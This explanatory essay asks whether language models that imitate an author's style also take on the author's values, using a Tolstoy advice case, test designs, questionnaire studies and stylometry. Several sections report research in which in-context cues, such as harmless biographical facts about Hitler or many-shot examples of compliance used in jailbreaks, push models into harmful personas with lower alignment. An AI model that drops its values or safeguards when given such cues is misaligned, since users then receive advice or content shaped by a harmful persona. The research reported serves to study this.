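# Does a Language Model That Imitates an Author's Style Also Take On the Author's Values?

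## What would count as importing an author's values?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, one word or piece of a word at a time. Because its training text includes novels, sermons, letters and newspaper columns, it can write in many voices. Author imitation means having a model write as a specific writer, by naming the writer, showing the model samples, or training it on the writer's texts. The model may copy only the writer's prose style, or it may also copy the writer's beliefs.

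Suppose a teenager breaks into a neighbour's flat and takes a laptop. The neighbour knows who did it and asks a chatbot whether to go to the police, requesting an answer in the style of Tolstoy's late writing. Without the style request, a typical chatbot would discuss the boy's age, the insurance claim and the option of talking to his parents first, and would treat a police report as a reasonable choice. Tolstoy in his last decades regarded courts and prisons as organised violence, and the hero of *Resurrection* (1899) finally decides that nobody is good enough to punish anybody else. With the style request, the model might give its usual advice in long, plain sentences with a biblical ring, or it might tell the neighbour to forgive the boy and stay away from the courts.

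The second reply would be a case of value import, which is a change in the moral stances, refusals or factual claims a model expresses that is caused by imitating a style. Some chatbots might have recommended forgiveness without imitating the style, so one reply isn't enough to show value import unless it is compared with a reply written without the imitation.

### Style, persona and the default voice

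Here, style means word choice, sentence structure, rhythm and tone, and values means what the speaker recommends, condemns or permits. *Test-Time-Matching* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division in a system for role-playing chatbots. The system first writes a "styleless" reply from a character's personality and background, then corrects it against stored facts about the character, and finally rewrites it in the character's manner. In the paper's example, one character agrees by saying "Wow, I agree with you" and another by saying "Well, well, well, I have to admit that you're right". The second agrees grudgingly, so whether the two take the same stance depends on how finely one measures stance.

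Other researchers define style differently. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) prompts for a neutral rewrite without "figurative language, emotional tone, or persuasive elements". Applied to a Tolstoy tract, that prompt would remove much of the tract's point along with its style. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) reduces a passage of fiction to bare statements, such as "Forrest admitted that he had bullied the Princess for many years". This keeps the event but loses anything the narrator's tone implied about the bullying. Tone therefore falls between style and values, and a study that counts it as style will find less value import than one that does not.

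A persona is the character or kind of writer whose words the model is producing, whether someone assigned it or the model inferred it from cues. The assistant default is how the model behaves when nobody asks for a persona or a style. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that this default is also a character. Developers take a model that can continue any text and train it further on curated conversations, human ratings and written principles until it reliably produces what a helpful, honest and harmless assistant might say. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three open models under 275 assigned roles. The default lay near one end of the main dimension along which the roles differed, close to roles such as consultant and reviewer and far from roles such as bard and ghost.

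A model's replies express values even when no style is requested. According to *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), most models give more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than people do. A model imports an author's values when imitating the author's style moves its replies away from that starting point. One possible explanation is that stylistic cues lead the model to respond like the sort of person who would write that way.

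There are several ways to give a model a style. One is a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, usually by the company that runs the chatbot. Another is to paste in-context samples into the prompt for the model to imitate. These samples don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) reproduces two prompts that use such samples. One tells the model to match an author's "tone, word choices, and sentence structure". The other also forbids "leaking any information" from the samples into the answer, so its designers evidently expected the model to pick up more than style from them.

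Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It changes the weights, and the model then writes in the style without being asked. In steering, researchers add a direction, which is a list of numbers, to the model's activations as it writes. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes to produce each word. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Lu and colleagues steered at a middle layer of the network, at every word-piece.

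### Stances, refusals and facts

The most obvious outcome is a moral stance, such as whether the answer favours reporting the boy or forgiving him. Refusals are another. If the neighbour then asked for a letter threatening to break the boy's arm, a chatbot would ordinarily decline, and one can check whether it still declines when imitating the author. Factual claims are a third. Tolstoy's fiction is full of useless doctors, and if a person with a high fever asked for advice in his style and read that medicine has never cured anyone, they would have received false information.

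These outcomes need separate measurement because one can change without the others. A model could advocate forgiveness and still refuse to write threats, or keep its refusals but give incorrect medical information. A moral question often has no agreed answer, so a tester can record only that the reply changed, whereas a factual claim can be marked wrong. Someone who asks for Tolstoy may also want Tolstoy's opinions, but hardly anyone wants medical advice based on what he believed.

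### Depicting a view and endorsing it

In Tolstoy's novella *The Kreutzer Sonata*, a man on a train tells a stranger how he came to kill his wife, and he also denounces sexual love, even within marriage. The killing and the denunciation appear in the same monologue, in the same prose. Tolstoy only depicts the killing, but he held the view about sexual love himself and wrote an afterword arguing for chastity in his own name.

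In 1961, the American literary critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" for the author whom readers infer from a text, as distinct from the living person who wrote it and from any narrator or character in it. The handbook entry *Implied Author* (2013) defines this figure by the work's "stylistic, ideological, and aesthetic properties", which include both style and outlook. Critics of the concept object that the implied author is only the reader's construct, and that Booth and his followers never showed how to identify one in a given text. The entry accepts both objections but keeps the term for lack of a better one.

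It also makes "the author's values" less definite than it sounds. According to the same entry, the late Tolstoy was much less convinced of many of his ideas than the implied authors of his late works. Dostoevsky's late novels, by contrast, show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked fiercely as a journalist. A model that has absorbed *Resurrection* could therefore express Tolstoy's ideas with more conviction than he had. Researchers have to decide before testing a model whether to compare it with the author's books or with the author.

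*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) was an early application of the idea of the implied author to language models. It used 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models that are now long outdated. Half the prompts told the model "you are" a certain kind of person, and half told it to "write in the style of" one. This is close to the distinction needed here, but Hamilton looked at recurring topics and compared the models with one another, without comparing the two wordings or examining values.

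A model can occupy any of these positions. When asked for the wife-killer's speech, it writes a character. When asked for an essay on punishment in Tolstoy's manner, it writes one with an implied author, which readers can take as pastiche. The neighbour, however, has asked for advice and may act on it. Only the model is giving advice in that conversation, so its answer functions as an endorsement, whatever goes on inside the model. A test of value import should therefore ask direct questions on behalf of someone who needs an answer, and should score fiction separately, if at all.

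Scorers also need a rule for intermediate replies, such as "Tolstoy would tell you to forgive him", which report the author's view without adopting it. Lu and colleagues faced a similar problem and graded each reply as fully in role, somewhat in role (the model still identifies as an AI but shows traits of the character), or not in role.

### A clean test

The request in the opening case, "in the style of the late Tolstoy," specifies a kind of sentence, but it also names a famous moralist who is discussed at length in the model's training data. A clean test separates the effects of the style and the name by putting the same questions to the same model under different conditions.

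| Condition | What the model receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No style | The question alone | The assistant default, the baseline for everything else |
| Style described, no name | "Use long, plain sentences and repeat key words" | Against no style: the effect of the prose features |
| Samples on a neutral topic | Passages by the author about, say, a horse race | Against the description: what real prose carries beyond a list of features |
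| Name, "write in the style of" | "Write in the style of Tolstoy" | Against the samples: what the name adds, including the author's reputation |
| "Answer as this author would" | "Answer as Tolstoy would" | Against "in the style of": the effect of openly asking for the author's views |
| Restyled afterwards | The finished default answer, with an order to rewrite it as Tolstoy | Against no style: whether rewriting alone alters the content |

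The fifth condition tells the model to answer as Tolstoy, so a model that gives his opinions is following instructions. The size of that change shows how much there was to import, and the other conditions can be compared against it. The second, third and fourth conditions are the interesting ones because the user has asked only for prose.

The third condition is the hardest to control. A model may recognise the author from the samples, which makes the condition equivalent to the fourth, where the author is named. A tester can check for this by asking the model who wrote the passages, much as *EDITORS Know Your Style!* instructs a model to identify authors by "writing style rather than content". Samples from an unpublished writer with known views would be safer. It is also hard to find a neutral topic in a moralist's work, since even the mowing scene in *Anna Karenina* expresses a view of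 honest labour.

The restyled answer serves as a control because the model produced the advice before any style was added, but it also needs checking in case the restyling changed that advice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of models rewriting personal narratives, found that the rewrites framed events more in retrospect and used fewer causal connectives, even when the models were told to preserve the writer's voice. Zhan and colleagues warn that removing style can change a sentence's meaning, and that adding it can do so when the model has too few of the character's lines to work from. One remedy is to reduce both versions to bare statements and compare those.

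The same scheme applies to fine-tuning and steering, where we compare the altered model with the unaltered one on identical questions that don't mention a style.

### Measuring the shift

For any question or set of questions, the value shift is a subtraction:

value shift = mean score under the style − mean score under the default

Here is the opening case with invented numbers. Raters score twenty replies per condition, each on a scale from 0 (go to the police) to 5 (forgive the boy and leave the law out of it). The default replies average 1.2. The average is 1.3 with a description of the style, 1.6 with neutral samples, 3.1 with the instruction "write in the style of Tolstoy", and 4.7 with "answer as Tolstoy would". The restyled answers average 1.4.

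Naming the style shifted the value score by 1.9 points (3.1 − 1.2). Rewriting alone accounts for about 0.2 of that (1.4 − 1.2), so most of the change happened while the model was deciding what to advise. The name had a far larger effect than the prose, since samples without a name shifted the score by only 0.4. The shift for the named style was a little over half the 3.5-point shift for open impersonation.

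The same subtraction works for the other outcomes. The mean score is a refusal rate when refusals count as 1 and compliances as 0, and it is an accuracy when right answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0.

A shift in a model's replies is hard to interpret without knowing how much its default replies vary. If default replies to one question already range from 0 to 3, a difference of 0.1 means little. The default also depends somewhat on the prompt. Lu and colleagues sampled theirs with no system prompt and with four bland ones, such as "Respond as yourself", to avoid mistaking the effect of one prompt for the model's normal behaviour. Raters can also see the style and may read an old-fashioned sentence as stern, and model judges have biases of their own.

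The direction of a shift in the model's score matters as much as its size. Perhaps any strong literary voice weakens the model's default values, and imitating Oscar Wilde would have moved the score to the same place. The model would still have imported values, but not Tolstoy's. To show that the values were Tolstoy's, a tester needs at least one other author, preferably one who supported prisons, whose name moves the score the other way.

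### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Many studies score models with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ) of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), a survey designed for people. It is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement everywhere builds on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first half asks how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" are to judging right and wrong. The second half asks how far respondents agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Respondents answer each item from 0 to 5. Thirty items are scored, six per foundation, and two more check whether respondents are paying attention. The original scoring adds up the six answers for each foundation, giving a total between 0 and 30, while studies of models usually report the average, between 0 and 5.

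Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to 15 models released in 2024 and 2025. They asked each item separately, ten times, and told the model to begin its answer with a number. They did this first with no persona, then with each of 100 short character descriptions. The table compares their no-persona averages with the questionnaire's own figures for politically moderate Americans, which are divided by six to match the scale. It also shows the value shift for persona 25, one of three that Costa and colleagues singled out for their large effects.

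| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 |
| Models, no persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Models, persona 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Value shift | +0.09 | −0.80 | +1.43 | +2.03 | +2.45 |

These are large shifts on a five-point scale, and they show that the questionnaire can detect a change. But they come from telling a model to role-play an assigned character, which resembles the fifth condition of the clean test, so they aren't evidence about prose style.

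The averages also hide large differences between models. Without a persona, purity scores ranged from 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.52 for GPT-4.1 Nano, so a shift can be interpreted only against the same model's baseline. GPT-4o Mini already scored the maximum of 5.00 on care, so no style could have raised it.

The questionnaire has known weaknesses even when people take it. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that items meant to measure the same foundation often correlate weakly with each other, particularly outside rich Western countries. It also cites an earlier study of 27 countries, which found that scores from the short form were unfit for comparison between countries. The paper's revised questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions. Under the old version, an author who hated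 inherited wealth and one who hated freeloaders could get the same fairness score.

A worse problem with models is that their MFQ scores can be a poor guide to the values in their advice. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the MFQ and two other surveys. Rewording the items had little effect, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers. They then asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and had another model judge which foundations the advice upheld. Correlations between the MFQ scores and the advice were weakly positive at best, and some were negative.

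Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, assigned models demographic personas, such as an old person or a right-wing one, and gave them a different survey of values. On the longer version of the survey, the models' answers shifted much as the answers of real people in those groups differ, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match in direction and 0 is no relation. When the researchers measured which of several prepared replies to everyday questions each model was most likely to produce, the similarity fell to −0.03. The study tested prepared replies rather than free writing, and demographic groups rather than authors. Still, a model can evidently fill in a questionnaire in character without giving everyday answers to match. A Tolstoy prompt that raises the purity score by two points has changed how the model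 completes a questionnaire. To learn what the model would tell the neighbour about the police, a tester has to ask it for that advice and score the reply.

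## Why might a writing style carry values at all?

A language model learns from pages whose prose and opinions usually came from the same person. A page containing "ye" and "verily" is more likely to mention sin later on than a page containing "tbh", and a model that has learned such regularities predicts the next word more accurately. According to the author-inference account of value import, a model predicts a text better when it can infer from the style who wrote it. That inference then shapes whatever the model writes next, including advice on subjects the samples didn't cover.

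"Guess" is shorthand. The account requires only that the activity inside the network differs depending on the likely writer and that this difference affects the output, even if the model never settles on a name.

### Guessing who wrote the page

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early statement of the idea. One of its examples is a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so to finish the sentence well, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would believe, rather than repeat what most people say.

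Andreas also demonstrated the mechanism with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy, although the training data had no author labels. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over A-type articles, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time. The network's internal state therefore contained information about the author, and that information controlled what the network wrote.

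The toy authors, however, had no style and differed only in what they asserted, so the network was inferring beliefs from other beliefs. A study of factual accuracy that Andreas reviews comes a little closer to testing the effect of style. In it, each test question followed a preface containing answers to unrelated questions. When the preface attributed those answers to a careful Professor Smith, the share of truthful replies rose from roughly 38% to 58%, and when the preface contained conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. But the helpful preface openly described the professor's wish to be truthful, so the model did not have to infer that wish from style. Andreas claims only that models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of a writer's beliefs and aims.

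### The arithmetic of author inference

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the account into two equations:

P(author | samples) ∝ P(author) × ∏ P(sample | author)

expected stance = Σ P(author | style) × stance of that author

P(author) is the prior, the probability of an author before the model has read any samples. P(sample | author) is the probability that this author would write that sample, and ∏ means we multiply these probabilities together. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every candidate author and then scale the results to add up to 1. The second equation averages the candidates' views, giving more weight to likelier authors.

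Odds are easier to work with when there are only two candidates. In the example of the neighbour who asks whether to report a stolen laptop, imagined prior odds of 1 to 10,000 favour the assistant over Tolstoy as the writer. If Tolstoy is 4.64 times as likely as the assistant to write each sample, each sample multiplies the odds that the writer is Tolstoy by 4.64. Six samples bring the odds to about even, because 4.64 to the sixth power is almost exactly 10,000. The last column uses the invented scores from the opening case, 1.2 for the assistant's usual advice and 4.7 for Tolstoy's.

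| Samples read | Odds for Tolstoy | Probability of Tolstoy | Expected stance (0 = police, 5 = forgive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1 to 4.6 | 18% | 1.82 |
| 6 | even | 50% | 2.95 |
| 7 | 4.6 to 1 | 82% | 4.08 |
| 8 | 21 to 1 | 96% | 4.54 |

The evidence grows steadily with each sample, but the advice hardly changes over the first three and then changes almost completely between the fifth and the eighth. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, as samples are added. A tester who pasted in three passages and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the author's prose carries no values.

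Real models have far more than two candidates, and this matters most when nobody has named the author. Suppose a description of Tolstoy's late prose leads the model to assign 10% probability to Tolstoy, 60% to old-fashioned preachers who approve of prisons and would score 0.4, and 30% to the assistant. The expected stance is 0.47 + 0.24 + 0.36 = 1.07, slightly below the default of 1.2, so Tolstoy's style would move the advice towards the police. On this account, an unnamed style brings in the average views of the people who write that way, which may differ from those of the author the user had in mind.

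Multiplying the samples' probabilities treats each sample as fresh evidence. Six passages from one novel repeat much of the same information, so they should count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with a discount:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N is the number of samples, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α sets how quickly extra samples count for less. When α is 0, the formula is the same as the calculation above. When α is 0.25, the Tolstoy example needs eleven samples instead of six to reach even odds. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using yes-or-no questions with sample answers that matched a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The formula predicted how many samples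 the model needed to switch to the persona, and the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.97. Steering towards the persona added a roughly constant amount to the log odds, as if it had changed the prior, so a steered model needed fewer samples to switch.

Those samples all had the same form and stated the persona's attitudes outright. Samples of ordinary prose vary much more in how much evidence each provides. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models update as they read stories, reports that the rate at which evidence accumulates "varies enormously" with the text. A page of Tolstoy on a prison convoy might provide far more evidence than a page on a horse race.

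The second equation also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model knows the author's stance. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested whether models predicted a participant's behaviour in psychology experiments better when facts about that person, such as age, were placed before the record of the experiment. The facts barely helped. Tolstoy left far more evidence of his opinions than an anonymous participant, but the result suggests that a model can know what sort of person is speaking and still predict that person's choices poorly. The values a model imports may therefore be closer to the author's reputation than to anything the author would have advised.

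### The assistant as one character among many

Andreas was writing mainly about models that continue text, whereas a chatbot starts out playing an assistant by default. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the model never fully commits to that character or any other. They compare a conversation to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick an object at the start, but the model only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A conversation likewise leaves open a range of characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

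At even odds, the expected stance of 2.95 could be the average of ten replies that advise the neighbour to forgive the boy and ten that discuss the insurance claim, rather than of twenty lukewarm replies. Once a reply has opened in Tolstoy's manner, its first sentences are further evidence that the writer is Tolstoy, so the model is less likely to return to the usual advice. A tester should therefore look at the spread of the replies as well as their mean.

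Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They argue that the first stage of training teaches a model many personas, and that the second stage, post-training, works as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the versions of the Assistant that would have given the approved reply more likely and the others less likely. In their formal statement of the model, the result is still a distribution over personas, which the text in a conversation can shift further. They explain some jailbreaks as shifts of this kind, in which a prompt full of examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

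In the Tolstoy example, post-training makes the prior odds as long as 1 to 10,000, but it doesn't remove Tolstoy from the range.

Part of the evidence comes from inside the models. Lu and colleagues' main dimension, which has the default assistant near one end, also exists in the models before post-training, where it seems to separate helpful, professional human characters from the rest. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training selects from an existing stock of characters. They also warn that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their view. They say they don't know how complete an explanation their view provides.

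### Switching persona with harmless facts

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tried to shift a model's persona without naming the new persona or showing the model any bad behaviour. They wrote question-and-answer pairs containing harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him by itself. They placed between zero and several dozen pairs in the context of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, as if it had already given those answers, and then asked one further question. Five questions tested identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth. Five others were unrelated to the facts, such as what the speaker would do as ruler of the world. For each number of facts, the researchers asked every question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 replies on identity and 100 on the unrelated questions.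 Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the replies matched Hitler's identity and scored the replies to the unrelated questions for alignment, from 0 to 100.

The share of replies that identified the speaker as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50% at about six facts. Over the same range, alignment on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. In the detailed results, Llama scored even lower, at 20 to 30 with 32 facts, so the size of the drop depends on where one measures it. It also depends on the questions, since on a broader set of 38, including many about daily life and science, the average fell only from about 91 to 74. About 90% of GPT-4.1's replies eventually adopted the identity, but its alignment was less affected, with scores staying between 70 and 80.

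The experiment matches the worked example less closely than it seems to, because it didn't measure a prior or how much each fact shifts the odds. Starting odds of 1 to a million, multiplied by ten with each fact, would also become even after six facts, though the curve would be steeper. Author inference predicts a sigmoid, but a model that solved the facts like a riddle and then role-played the person they described would produce much the same curve.

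In a control experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed the biographical facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and put formatting tags around the facts. Tagged questions then brought out the Hitler persona, and untagged questions mostly brought out the assistant. When the researchers moved the tags to the assistant answers, the pattern reversed. A long or unusual context can't explain this difference, because the model received the same mixture for both kinds of question. The experiment also shows that a purely formal cue can select a persona, though only after the model has learned from the context what the cue goes with.

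The other control comes from a follow-up by Kim, Berczi and Ududec with nine personas and thirteen models. Models identified as the persona more than 50% of the time after being given three to ten facts. They fully took on harmless figures and gave almost no misaligned replies, but when they took on harmful figures, they expressed those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. This is the stronger control for whether values carry over, because it shows that the change in values depends on who the persona is. Earlier work, such as *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026), had already produced broad misbehaviour with examples in the prompt, but Kim and colleagues point out that those examples contained the bad behaviour itself.

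The effect depends heavily on fame. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied the same method to Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin and Machiavelli and five of them types such as a Victorian spiritualist. With six facts, the model gave the right identity in only 10.4% of replies, and with 32 facts it did so in 50.4%. The better-known characters reached 80 to 100%, while the obscure ones stayed at zero. A judge also rated, from 0 to 100, how far answers to open questions were in character. The average was 30 with 32 facts and 59 with a system prompt that named and described the person, even though every reply to the identity questions was correct with that prompt. A model can evidently give the right name without taking on most of the character's outlook.

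Berczi and colleagues describe the effect as largely role-play, in which the models infer that the user wants a persona, work out which one, and play it. They were replying to a reader who had tried a variant of the original experiment and reported that Llama's output often included remarks on the pattern, such as that someone seemed to be assembling a profile. Berczi and colleagues had seen the same thing. *Personascope*, a later paper by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, classes both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 as permissive models, meaning that they readily take on a persona where others refuse. The headline figures therefore come from models that adopt personas unusually easily.

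The experiment's main limit as evidence about author imitation is that it uses biographical facts, which are content rather than style. Enough of these facts identify a person as directly as a name does, so the experiment is closer to asking a model to "answer as Tolstoy would" than to showing it a page of Tolstoy's prose.

### Context that nobody meant as a cue

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested whether a model's values change when the context doesn't suggest any particular person. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the results describe an old model. They gave it two questionnaires, one on ten personal values such as benevolence and tradition, and the other on six cultural values such as individualism. In the first experiment, they placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six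 music genres, from classical to gospel, before each question. In the second, they wrote the question itself in different formats, including a chat message, a configuration file and C++ code. In the third, they asked the question after a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. They ran each questionnaire 50 times per context, with the answer options in a new random order each time.

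The conversation topics and the text formats each produced statistically significant shifts in all sixteen values. The music paragraphs did so for all except the personal value of power and the cultural values of power distance and masculinity. Benevolence scores were lower with questions in C++ format than in chat format, and indulgence scores were higher with a conversation about jokes than with one about grammar.

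Kovač and colleagues conclude that every prompt puts a model into some perspective, whether or not anyone intended it. They prefer "perspective" to "character" because a computer log has a typical context and typical contents but no personality. Their finding that irrelevant context changed the expressed values is consistent with author inference. But they describe the shifts as hard to predict, and a shift is only weak evidence for an account that could have explained one in any direction. The music paragraphs also differed in subject but shared the same encyclopedic prose, so they don't test style. The text formats do vary the form of the question, but C++ is very different from an author's voice. Song and colleagues' comparison of questionnaires with everyday replies is also a reason to doubt that these shifts would have appeared in advice.

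### Style as a separate control

The rival account is that post-training breaks the link between style and values. People often ask chatbots to explain a tax form as a pirate or turn an apology into a sonnet. Developers reward replies that change the wording but keep the tax advice correct, and they reward refusing dangerous requests, whatever voice the model is using. After enough such examples, a model may treat style as a separate setting, like the language of the reply. Some developers build this separation into their training data. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a system for rewriting chat data in many voices, adds a separate style section to the responding model's instructions.

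Marks and colleagues don't propose this rival explanation, but some of their observations leave room for it. They allow that post-training may add simple mechanisms that don't belong to any persona, such as a filter on everything the model writes. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text, it always changed the subject, so some limits hold outside the Assistant's voice. Studies that compare models before and after post-training have also found a few internal features that exist only afterwards, under 1% in one case, and these often relate to behaviours such as refusal. None of this shows that models have a separate control for prose style.

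Author inference can also explain part of what the rival account predicts. If a user asks for Tolstoy's prose, both Tolstoy and an assistant would write it, so the long plain sentences barely change the odds between them, and the assistant remains the likelier speaker. Marks and colleagues reason similarly about training: insecure code is a sign of malice only if the user didn't ask for it. On this reasoning, a style should carry more of its author's values when no request explains it, for instance in samples presented as the model's own earlier replies, than when the user asks for it.

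The accounts differ most clearly where no name appears.

| Test | Author inference predicts | A separate style control predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Style described, no name | A small shift towards the average views of people who write that way | No shift |
| More and more neutral samples by a famous author | Little change at first, then a steep shift as the author becomes recognisable | Better imitation, same advice |
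| Samples by an unpublished writer | A shift towards known writers with similar prose | No shift |
| Two authors with similar prose and opposite views | Similar shifts until the model can tell them apart | No shift for either |
| For comparison: "write in the style of Tolstoy" | A large shift, unless the request itself explains the style | Little or no shift |

Each account could also be right about a different outcome. Post-training focuses on refusals and factual accuracy much more than on moral questions such as whether a neighbour should forgive a thief. The model's moral advice might therefore shift toward the inferred author's values while its refusals stay the same.

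Results are mixed on whether a model takes on a persona from cues that don't name anyone. Berczi and colleagues gave models up to 90 samples containing archaic bird names, a word choice that suggests a nineteenth-century writer. They found essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on the same kind of data had changed models' answers in earlier work. They suggest that samples in a prompt need to point to a coherent character who is well represented in the training data. If so, pasting in text in the style of no one famous would pass on very little of the writer's values. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports the opposite, with cues that reveal even less about a writer. The context was filled with nonsensical but harmless questions and yes-or-no answers, and only the answers varied. The models picked up enough about the persona behind the answers to act on it in questions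 about safety. One difference is that those answers came from a persona that behaved consistently, whereas a list of old bird names fits almost any naturalist of the period, whatever their morals.

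## How closely do models imitate an author's writing?

We can test either account only if the model can reproduce the author's prose. If a model reads six pages of Tolstoy and still writes like a chatbot, we can't learn from its unchanged advice about the police whether his style carries his values. Researchers have mostly studied imitation because they worry about fraud or copyright, so they have measured the style of the imitations much more carefully than the advice in them.

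### How stylometry decides who wrote a text

Stylometry is the statistical measurement of writing style, usually to decide whether two texts share an author. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The forensic linguists on the case could still tell his emails from hers, because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

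Many current methods turn each text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. A neural network learns to give similar lists to texts by one person and dissimilar lists to texts by different people. The usual measure of how far apart two texts are is the cosine distance:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. To get a · b, we multiply the matching numbers and add up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, a text at (4, 3) would be 0.04 away from a text at (3, 4) and 0.40 away from a text at (0, 5).

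In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used Amazon product reviews to set a distance threshold for judging whether two texts have the same author. They took two reviews from each of 2,144 people and found an average distance of 0.20 between reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. The cut-off that best separated the two groups was 0.2648. A random same-author pair is closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time. The threshold applies to only one embedding model, and the best thresholds for the six models they compared ranged from 0.12 to 0.40.

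Forensic analysts often want the strength of the evidence rather than a yes or no, so Zeng and Nini convert each score into a log-likelihood ratio:

log-likelihood ratio = log [P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors)]

A positive number supports a single author, a negative number supports two, and a number near zero is inconclusive.

Subject matter can skew the results of these methods, since two camera enthusiasts will share a lot of vocabulary. Some embedding models, such as LUAR and StyleDistance, are designed to capture only the habits that a writer keeps from topic to topic. Another solution is to mask the content by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, while leaving punctuation and small words such as "the" and "of". After masking, "forgive the boy" and "report the boy" both become "VERB the NOUN". A method that removes this much content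 can't detect a stance, so even a perfect style score wouldn't show whether a model had taken on the author's values.

### Private writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate more than 400 ordinary people who had written news articles, emails, Reddit posts or blogs. For each text, the model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what the new text should say. Each model wrote over 40,000 texts. The researchers then trained two kinds of classifier. A verifier decided whether the imitation and the person's real text on the same content had the same author. An attribution model ranked the 50 to 150 candidate authors in that genre, and the imitation passed if the person it imitated ranked in the top five.

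Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone, without any samples. The table shows the average pass rates for those four.

| | Verified, no samples | Verified, five samples | In top five, no samples | In top five, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| Email | 85% | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Reddit | 53% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% | 18% | 40% |

The verifier accepted 94% of news articles and 85% of emails from models that had seen no samples of the person's writing. These models had no information about the person's style, so most of the success in those genres must come from the content or the genre. Adding samples raised the acceptance rate by only two points for news and eleven for email. Samples helped more with attribution, roughly doubling the pass rate for emails and blogs, so the models did learn something about style from them.

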